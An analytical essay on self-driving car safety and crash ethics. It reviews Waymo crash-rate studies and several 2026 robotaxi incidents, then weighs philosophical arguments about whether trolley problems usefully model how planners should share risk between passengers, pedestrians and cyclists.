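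Outside researchers have confirmed the general pattern. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used federal crash reports. Companies must report even trivial contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often, and other drivers ran into them 40 per cent less often. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Austin's rate was slightly worse than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

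Both analyses rely on mileage supplied by Waymo and on a human benchmark that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, so these results do not establish that its cars meet the legal standard of a careful and competent driver. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so they have fewer occupants to injure. This has little effect on the pedestrian and cyclist figures, since an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one can.

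The most important gap for this question is freeways. The institute's study covers a period when driverless Waymo cars did not use them, and Waymo's own comparison is limited to surface streets. Freeways are where a car can most often swerve but not stop. Their absence means that the best available record comes from roads on which a choice of victims is least likely. Hölzer uses the term "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that drives well in one environment will do so in others. (ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system can drive safely.)

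Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human driving leave out such crashes too. If a Waymo swerved and two other vehicles then hit each other, the crash would not appear in the comparison, although it would be relevant to who bears the risk of a swerve.

### Counting the choices

People who call these choices rare mostly rely on never having seen one. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said its cars had driven millions of miles without facing anything like a choice between a baby stroller and a grandmother, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Iagnemma notes that such collisions do not appear in the news or in court decisions. Neither he nor Chatham cites a systematic count, and Anthony and De Freitas do not either.

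News and court reports could easily miss cases where a driver faced a choice of whom to hit. When a driver brakes and hits the person ahead instead of swerving into someone else, the crash looks ordinary, and a report might never mention the other person.

Those who think the problem matters have no count of real cases either. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At a hypothetical rate of one case per 12 billion miles, that would mean about 1,000 cases a year, so rarity alone is not enough reason to dismiss the problem. Keeling (2019) also rejects the "Not Going to Happen Argument".

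Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show how often such cases occur. If there were one case per 12 billion miles, the expected number in Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be 0.02, so finding none would be unsurprising. But finding none would also be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, with a rate as high as three per 271.3 million miles, or one per 90 million. Over the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, the lower rate would produce about 270 cases and the higher rate about 35,000.

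To count how often a planner faced a choice of whom to hit, an investigator would have to reconstruct the moments before each crash and work out which trajectories the car could still have followed, whether all of them led to a collision, and whether they would have hit different people. Even the simpler analysis by Teoh and colleagues took a lot of reading. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then to 736 usable ones. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the coding, and they discussed any remaining disagreements. They recorded the type of crash and whether the self-driving car was the main contributor, but not whether it could have taken another path.

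Robotaxi companies could estimate this frequency much better, because their cars record the positions of the people around them. The roughly 183 injury crashes are few enough to reconstruct, and the three serious ones would be a good place to start. Near misses would matter too, because a car that takes a one-in-ten risk of hitting one person to avoid a one-in-five risk of hitting another usually hits nobody, and no crash database records the choice.

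### Three incidents from 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. Teoh and colleagues report that the child had minor injuries, and they don't mention anyone else the car might have hit instead. The obvious questions are whether the car was going slowly enough for a street near a school and how soon it could have detected the child.

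In such a case, choosing a slightly lower speed a few seconds earlier can matter more than anything the planner does at the end. If a child steps out 6 m ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², ignoring reaction time. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking equally hard would still be moving at 19 km/h when it hit the child. These figures are invented for illustration and do not describe the Santa Monica crash.

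A Waymo collided with a motorcycle on the Old Kent Road in London on 27 June. O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, reports the company's statement that a person had been driving the car manually, though many people treated a photograph of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. As O'Malley understands it, the driver switched off the software while the car was waiting in traffic, then pulled out to turn right and hit the motorcyclist, who was able to walk afterwards. If that account is correct, the planner made no decision, and the driver faced only the ordinary one of whether the road was clear enough to turn.

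The third case is a pattern of incidents rather than a single crash. In July, the US road safety agency NHTSA warned that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with police and other emergency workers (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). A car that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient elsewhere by delaying help, and crash statistics do not capture such delays. The planner has to recognise the situation and get out of the way, perhaps by breaking a traffic rule. It does not have to choose whom to hit, but what it does still affects who comes to harm.

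None of the three descriptions includes a choice between victims. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often such choices arise, but they are consistent with the view that speed, caution and perception cause more problems than such choices do.

### The cases that remain

The industry has mostly rejected the idea that its cars will choose victims. In an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, an expert said manufacturers would describe their work as programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems. The example was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which does not rank evasive manoeuvres or specify what a car should do when none exists. A manufacturer that follows RSS therefore still needs another way to choose.

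In August 2026, the French car magazine Caradisiac reported in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* that David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, had called the trolley problem a myth. The article explained that, in theory, a self-driving car could not get into a situation where it was unable to prevent an accident, but followed this explanation with the question "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

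Taken literally, the claim is false, because a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent another driver from running into it. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes. A more modest claim, that a well-driven car will hardly ever have to choose between victims, is much easier to defend, and three kinds of cases test it.

The first is brake failure. The Moral Machine's dilemmas depend on failed brakes, because a car that can brake usually doesn't have to choose whom to hit. Suppose a car at 50 km/h, an ordinary city speed, loses its main brakes and can slow down at only 2 m/s² by other means. It now needs 48 m to stop but still only about 12 m to swerve around someone, which leaves a range of 36 m in which it can swerve but not stop. A backup braking system narrows that range. The car would face a choice of victims only if both systems failed while people stood in both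 paths. That must be very rare, but careful driving can't rule it out completely.

Sudden intrusions are more common. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can neither stop in time nor swerve 2 m to the side. Braking still cuts the impact speed to about 21 km/h, so it is worthwhile, and steering towards someone else would gain little. An oncoming car that crosses the centre line on a fast road presents a harder choice, since the only escape may be towards a cyclist at the edge. Such cases probably come closest to a real trolley problem. Waymo's nine head-on crashes in which airbags deployed, against an expected 13, are too few to prove any improvement over human drivers.

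Another vehicle can also cause the intrusion, as in a crash Teoh and colleagues describe, where a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. Even if it could not have avoided the first contact, it should not have kept moving afterwards. That was a failure of perception or response rather than a choice between victims.

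The most ordinary case is a choice between a frontal crash and a rear-end one. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with another vehicle close behind when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. The car can stop just in time by braking at 4.8 m/s², or well short of the pedestrian by braking at 8 m/s². If the following driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², they need a gap of about 14 m to avoid hitting the car if it brakes hard, but only about 6 m if it brakes more gently. Gentler braking protects the people behind but leaves the pedestrian no margin for error.

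A planner can face this choice at everyday speeds, with no mechanical failure. The choice is how to divide risk between the pedestrian and the following driver, since neither crash is certain and the car can brake more or less hard. The planner could give the pedestrian a metre or two of margin and still leave the following driver more room than an emergency stop would. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had fewer frontal crashes and fewer rear-end crashes, so the cars do not seem to have reduced frontal crashes by stopping so abruptly that others run into them. Rear-end crashes fell by less, as one would expect when the other driver controls the gap.

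Companies also have a commercial reason to call these cases mythical. According to Freewheeling, a Mercedes-Benz executive said in 2016 that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives first, and the company retracted the statement within about a week, after a public backlash. Published reconstructions are therefore more useful than the industry's assurances, although a commercial motive does not make its claim wrong.

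## Whether trolley problems are a useful model for driving ethics

Trolley cases could reveal principles that apply to ordinary driving even if cars never have to choose a victim. They could also mislead even if such choices were common. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) criticises the use of these cases but rejects the objection that they are too rare to matter. Over enough miles the rare cases will occur, and a car needs some programmed response whether or not they do.

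Himmelreich distinguishes a trolley case from the trolley problem. A trolley case is a single dilemma in which a collision is certain, the agent can choose who suffers, and every outcome is known. The trolley problem is the puzzle of why two similar cases call for different answers, as with Foot's trolley driver and the surgeon. Philosophers mostly compared cases to look for principles. Much writing on self-driving cars instead treats a single case as a model of what the car will face, and most objections are to that use.

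### How driving differs from the trolley case

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids argue that this case resembles the trolley driver's choice only superficially.

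Nyholm and Smids first point out that trolley problems and automated driving differ in who decides and when. The trolley driver decides alone and on the spot, knowing only the few facts the philosopher supplies. Engineers, lawyers, citizens and others settle a car's response in advance, and they can consider anything they think relevant. The timing may change the answer, because, they note, minimising expected deaths can seem easier to justify as a plan than as a standard for judging someone in an emergency. Germany's ethics commission used similar reasoning when it allowed cars to be programmed with a general aim of reducing injuries.

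Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm and Smids cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who pointed out that real trams have operators and regulators, and that a bystander who meddled with the switch would be criminally responsible for any death. After a real crash, people immediately ask whose fault it was. In the example, the truck driver created the danger and the pedestrian did nothing to cause it.

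Finally, the car can only estimate the truck's weight, whether the truck's driver will steer back and whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian to save five passengers if doing so were certain to kill him, but might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him. Trolley cases do not help to find the probability, between 1 and 100 per cent, at which the answer changes.

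Uncertainty about outcomes seems to be the most serious difference between trolley problems and driving. A philosopher could easily write a trolley case in which a committee decides a year ahead, or in which the five people were trespassing, but adding probabilities raises questions that don't arise in the original cases.

Noah Goodall reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to Himmelreich's summary, Goodall objected that trolley cases offer only two options, assume known outcomes and perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and rarely happen. Goodall proposed risk management instead, which the Munich planner puts into practice.

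Goodall thought that risk management still raises moral questions. One of his examples is a Google patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from trucks to small cars without anyone's consent. He also warned that a car that always minimised injury would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

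### Crossings and left turns

Himmelreich suspects that the assumptions of a trolley case conflict on real roads. A car slow enough to control might only injure its passenger if it hits a wall, but could still kill a pedestrian. A car fast enough to kill either of them is probably out of control. This argument is a good reason to doubt the popular case of one passenger against one pedestrian. It is less convincing when both potential victims are on foot, because a car at 100 km/h can sometimes steer around one person when it has no room to stop.

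Himmelreich would rather study a car approaching a crossing with poor visibility, or turning left through oncoming traffic. Human drivers handle these situations by feel, but engineers have to specify exactly how much a car slows down, or train it to decide. The result applies at every crossing to every car with the same software, so a small change in a fleet's settings can affect the number of people killed on the roads far more than one driver's habits do.

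Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the problem. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to give way varied with age, race and income. The law can also create bad incentives. In the United States, the damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost. Suppose a death costs the manufacturer $3 million on average in a rich district and $1 million in a poor one. A manufacturer that wanted the same expected liability in both could let its cars take three times the risk of killing someone in the poor district. A trolley case would be unlikely to reveal this incentive, because it leaves out any lawsuit that follows the death.

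Himmelreich's other objection is that a trolley case asks what one person should do, whereas people who disagree about morality have to settle on a common policy. Iagnemma also stresses the lack of agreement, but concludes that regulators can do little about such cases. That conclusion does not follow, because the car's software will produce some response anyway, and the manufacturer will decide what it is if regulators don't.

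### Dilemmas as exam questions

Some researchers have used dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake. A benchmark combines a set of data with a way of scoring performance on it. If the data are votes from the Moral Machine experiment, the score measures how closely a car's choices match the voters', and a developer may then report that agreement as ethical quality.

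LaCroix argues that a dilemma is designed to have no right answer. Philosophers conclude from the trolley problem that if you judge the driver and the surgeon differently, a certain distinction may explain why. LaCroix is particularly worried that companies could call a car ethical because it had scored well on a test that everyone in the field had come to accept.

The warning about labels is right, and it applies to anyone who treats Noothigattu and colleagues' figure of 98.2 per cent as a moral grade. It is less of a problem for the Moral Machine itself. A co-author told CNRS News that the goal was to anticipate public outrage, not to make lawmakers follow the preferences people expressed in the survey. LaCroix also accepts that dilemmas could serve as a test if people had already settled on the correct moral theory. A company could use them more modestly, to check whether its planner follows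 the company's announced policy.

### Keeling's defence

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, is willing to grant that cars will never meet a trolley case. He compares such cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law predicts how real gases behave in a wide range of conditions. Similarly, an artificial case might isolate how one feature of an action affects whether it is permissible.

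Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. If only harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so something besides harm must matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

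Keeling directs this argument at De Freitas and two co-authors, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. They may not hold the view he refutes, since a main safety goal leaves room for other considerations. But the example counts against a planner whose cost function contains only total expected harm.

The comparison with physics is weak because physicists can measure real gases to learn roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but nobody can measure where a moral principle stops applying. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) say the most promising defence of unrealistic cases is that a stable difference between people's responses to two similar cases matters more than how far-fetched both cases are. They leave open whether this defence succeeds.

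Keeling's answer to the objection about risk is to split the decision in two. In the standard model, the car chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\, u(x_i)$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is how strongly the car believes that the world is in state *i*, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would lead to in that state. A pedestrian who steps out and one who stays on the kerb would be two such states. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to determine *u*, which the car needs whether or not it is certain of the outcome.

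He concedes more to the engineers, agreeing that an algorithm that takes dilemmas as its input would assume knowledge that cars lack and would fit poorly with neural networks. But he argues that a moral principle can guide the people who design a car without being programmed into it. He also agrees with Himmelreich that a policy needs broad public acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough, since the public could accept something immoral. A policy can also rest partly on moral arguments and still be widely accepted, as laws against theft and murder are.

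Nyholm has since moved some way towards Keeling's position. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) recommends the trolley comparison as one method among several, and argues that it is at least indirectly useful because listing the differences shows what matters on real roads. This is a weak standard of usefulness, since any misleading comparison meets it once somebody has explained what is wrong with the comparison.

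### The statistical trolley problem

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) applies the trolley dilemma to ordinary driving. Small choices of speed and lane position, repeated over millions of trips, determine how deaths are distributed among road users, even if no car ever has to choose a victim. Similarly, a bull bar, the rigid metal frame on the front of some vehicles, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, so fitting many of them shifts injuries from one group to another.

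Suppose a company's self-driving cars pass between a truck in the next lane and a cyclist at the kerb a billion times a year. One in five collisions with a truck kills a passenger in the car, and one in two collisions with a cyclist kills the cyclist. The company can keep its cars in the middle of the gap or move them 20 cm closer to the cyclist. All the figures are invented.

| Position | Truck collisions | Cyclist collisions | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total killed |
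|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 40 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 20 cm nearer the cyclist | 15 | 26 | 3 | 13 | 16 |

Moving over saves five passengers a year but causes three more cyclist deaths. It raises a cyclist's risk of death in any single pass by three in a billion, which nobody would notice. Even after a year, no investigator could tell which of the 13 dead cyclists would have survived if the cars had stayed in the middle.

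Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* raises the same kind of question by describing a car that could drive closer to a single cyclist to lower its risk of hitting a vehicle with four occupants. This is also close to Himmelreich's point about scale, although he treats ordinary driving as an alternative to trolley cases, while Bonnefon and colleagues treat it as a version of them.

### Do the principles survive without certainty?

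The statistical version keeps the conflict from the trolley problem, because some people become safer at other people's expense. It drops the certainty, the identified victims, and the act of redirecting harm. A trolley follows its track unless somebody turns it, but a car's position in a lane has no such default. The middle of the lane and the middle of the gap between a truck and a cyclist are usually different places, and the planner has to choose one.

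This makes some familiar principles hard to apply. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so puts others at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley. Hölzer's 2025 proposal that cars should brake by default would often have the same effect. Both rules are clear in an emergency. When applied to lane position, however, Lawlor's rule would forbid the car to move towards the cyclist. If the car had started near the cyclist, the rule would also forbid it to move away whenever that put the truck driver at any risk.

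Reasoning about expected harm carries over most easily from trolley problems to driving. Anyone who prefers one death to five can also prefer 16 deaths to 18, and would move the cars over.

A second approach compares individual claims and picks the option that gives nobody a very strong complaint. In the trolley case, each of the six people stands to lose their life. On the road, the strength of a claim depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose a million passengers each make 1,000 of the billion passes, while the same cars pass 200,000 cyclists 5,000 times each. Moving over lowers each passenger's yearly risk of death from 8 to 3 in a million, and raises each cyclist's from 50 to 65 in a million. Each cyclist's risk rises three times as much as each passenger's falls, and the cyclists were already in more danger, so the cars should stay in the middle.

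But we can also judge claims by how things turn out. A cyclist who dies loses everything, as does a passenger, so the claims on both sides are equally strong, and if we break the tie by numbers, the cars should move over. The two ways of judging agree in a trolley case because every outcome is certain, so no trolley case can show which of them is right. This is a gap in Keeling's reply, which treats risk as a separate step that follows once outcomes have values, even though how to treat risk is part of the disagreement.

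Suppose a car must hit one of two people who are alike in every relevant way. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than always to hit the person on the right, but if the two deaths are equally bad, the formula gives both policies the same score. Keeling could reply that the procedure's fairness is part of the outcome, since he defines outcomes broadly. He would then need cases that involve chance to find out how much fairness is worth.

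Strict prohibitions are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a designer forbids the car to kill a pedestrian to save five passengers, but allows it to take a 1 per cent chance of killing one to save them. Over 1,000 such emergencies, the cars would kill ten pedestrians on average, and the chance of killing none would be about one in 23,000. The designer therefore knows that the policy will almost certainly kill people. Whether this breaks the prohibition depends on whether the prohibition applies to each manoeuvre or to the policy as a whole. The trolley problem doesn't raise this question, because its driver makes only one manoeuvre.

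Standard trolley cases also remove fault, by making everyone equally innocent. According to Nyholm, the philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both think that people who create a danger may have to bear more of it. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find the early trolley papers more helpful, since these offer ways to distinguish people involved in a danger from people who are not. A planner can take fault into account when it detects a particular truck drifting over its line. Fault is much harder to build into a general policy. If the car gives every truck an extra 20 cm of clearance because some truck drivers drift, cyclists who have done nothing wrong bear the added risk.

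Several of these ideas correspond roughly to terms in the Munich planner. Its average-risk term represents expected harm, its responsibility term represents fault, and its worst-off term represents claims judged by how things could turn out. When the terms conflict, the result depends on their weights, so people building a planner still have to address the philosophical argument.

The car could also slow down and let the truck go ahead, which would lower both risks and delay the passengers by a few seconds. Trolley cases exclude such options by design. Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison, asked to choose between rescuing five people and rescuing one with a single lifeboat, refused and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Her answer is of little use to someone already in the boat, but a company can apply it while it is still choosing how fast its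 cars drive.

Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book still starts from dilemmas, while Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2026 simulations are closer to the statistical version because they deal with sharing risk in ordinary manoeuvres. But Tolksdorf and colleagues start by assuming that both sides' risks get equal weight, so their simulations cannot show whether equal weighting is fair.

### The social dilemma of self-protective cars

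Even a fair way of sharing risk might put buyers off. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of people in the United States, conducted in 2015 with 182 to 451 participants each. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Himmelreich counts the discovery of this conflict among the useful results of trolley cases.

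| What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% said yes |
| Likelihood of buying a car, imagining a family member on board | 50 out of 100 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| Points out of 100 for a car that kills its passenger to save ten people | 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
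| Should the law force cars to make such a sacrifice to save ten people? | Average agreement between 33 and 46 out of 100 |
| Likelihood of buying a car | 59 out of 100 without such a law, 21 with it |

The purchase figures and the points are medians, and the range for legal enforcement is a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Programming cars to minimise deaths creates a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars did so, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might delay a safer technology and cause more deaths than it prevents.

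Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, self-protective cars would kill 20, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 19. If a law requiring death-minimising cars delayed the switch to self-driving cars by a year, 80 more people would die during the delay, and the law would take 80 years to save that many lives. This assumes that the two kinds of car differ only in rare emergencies. If they also differed in speed and lane position on every trip, and the death-minimising cars killed only 10 people a year, the law would save that many lives in eight years.

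The surveys measured what people said about a product they could not buy, in scenarios where someone was certain to die. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say the gap between 59 and 21 may not persist. Robotaxis also weaken the link between settings and sales, because passengers choose a ride instead of a car and cannot find out how the planner ranks them against a cyclist.

Later evidence about small risks is more encouraging. In a survey by Krügel and Uhl, German participants accepted some extra risk to themselves when they imagined riding in the car. The survey asked about a slightly higher chance of a crash instead of certain death, so it is not a replication. But it suggests that people who would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them could still accept one that shares risk on every trip.

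Some philosophers would not leave the choice to buyers. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) defends a principle of fairness that rules out cars that systematically put their occupants ahead of people in other vehicles. A setting that openly favors occupants would clearly break this principle, and Mercedes-Benz quickly withdrew its suggestion of one in 2016. The 20 cm move would be harder to challenge because, although it protects the company's customers at the expense of cyclists, the company could truthfully advertise it as saving two lives a year.
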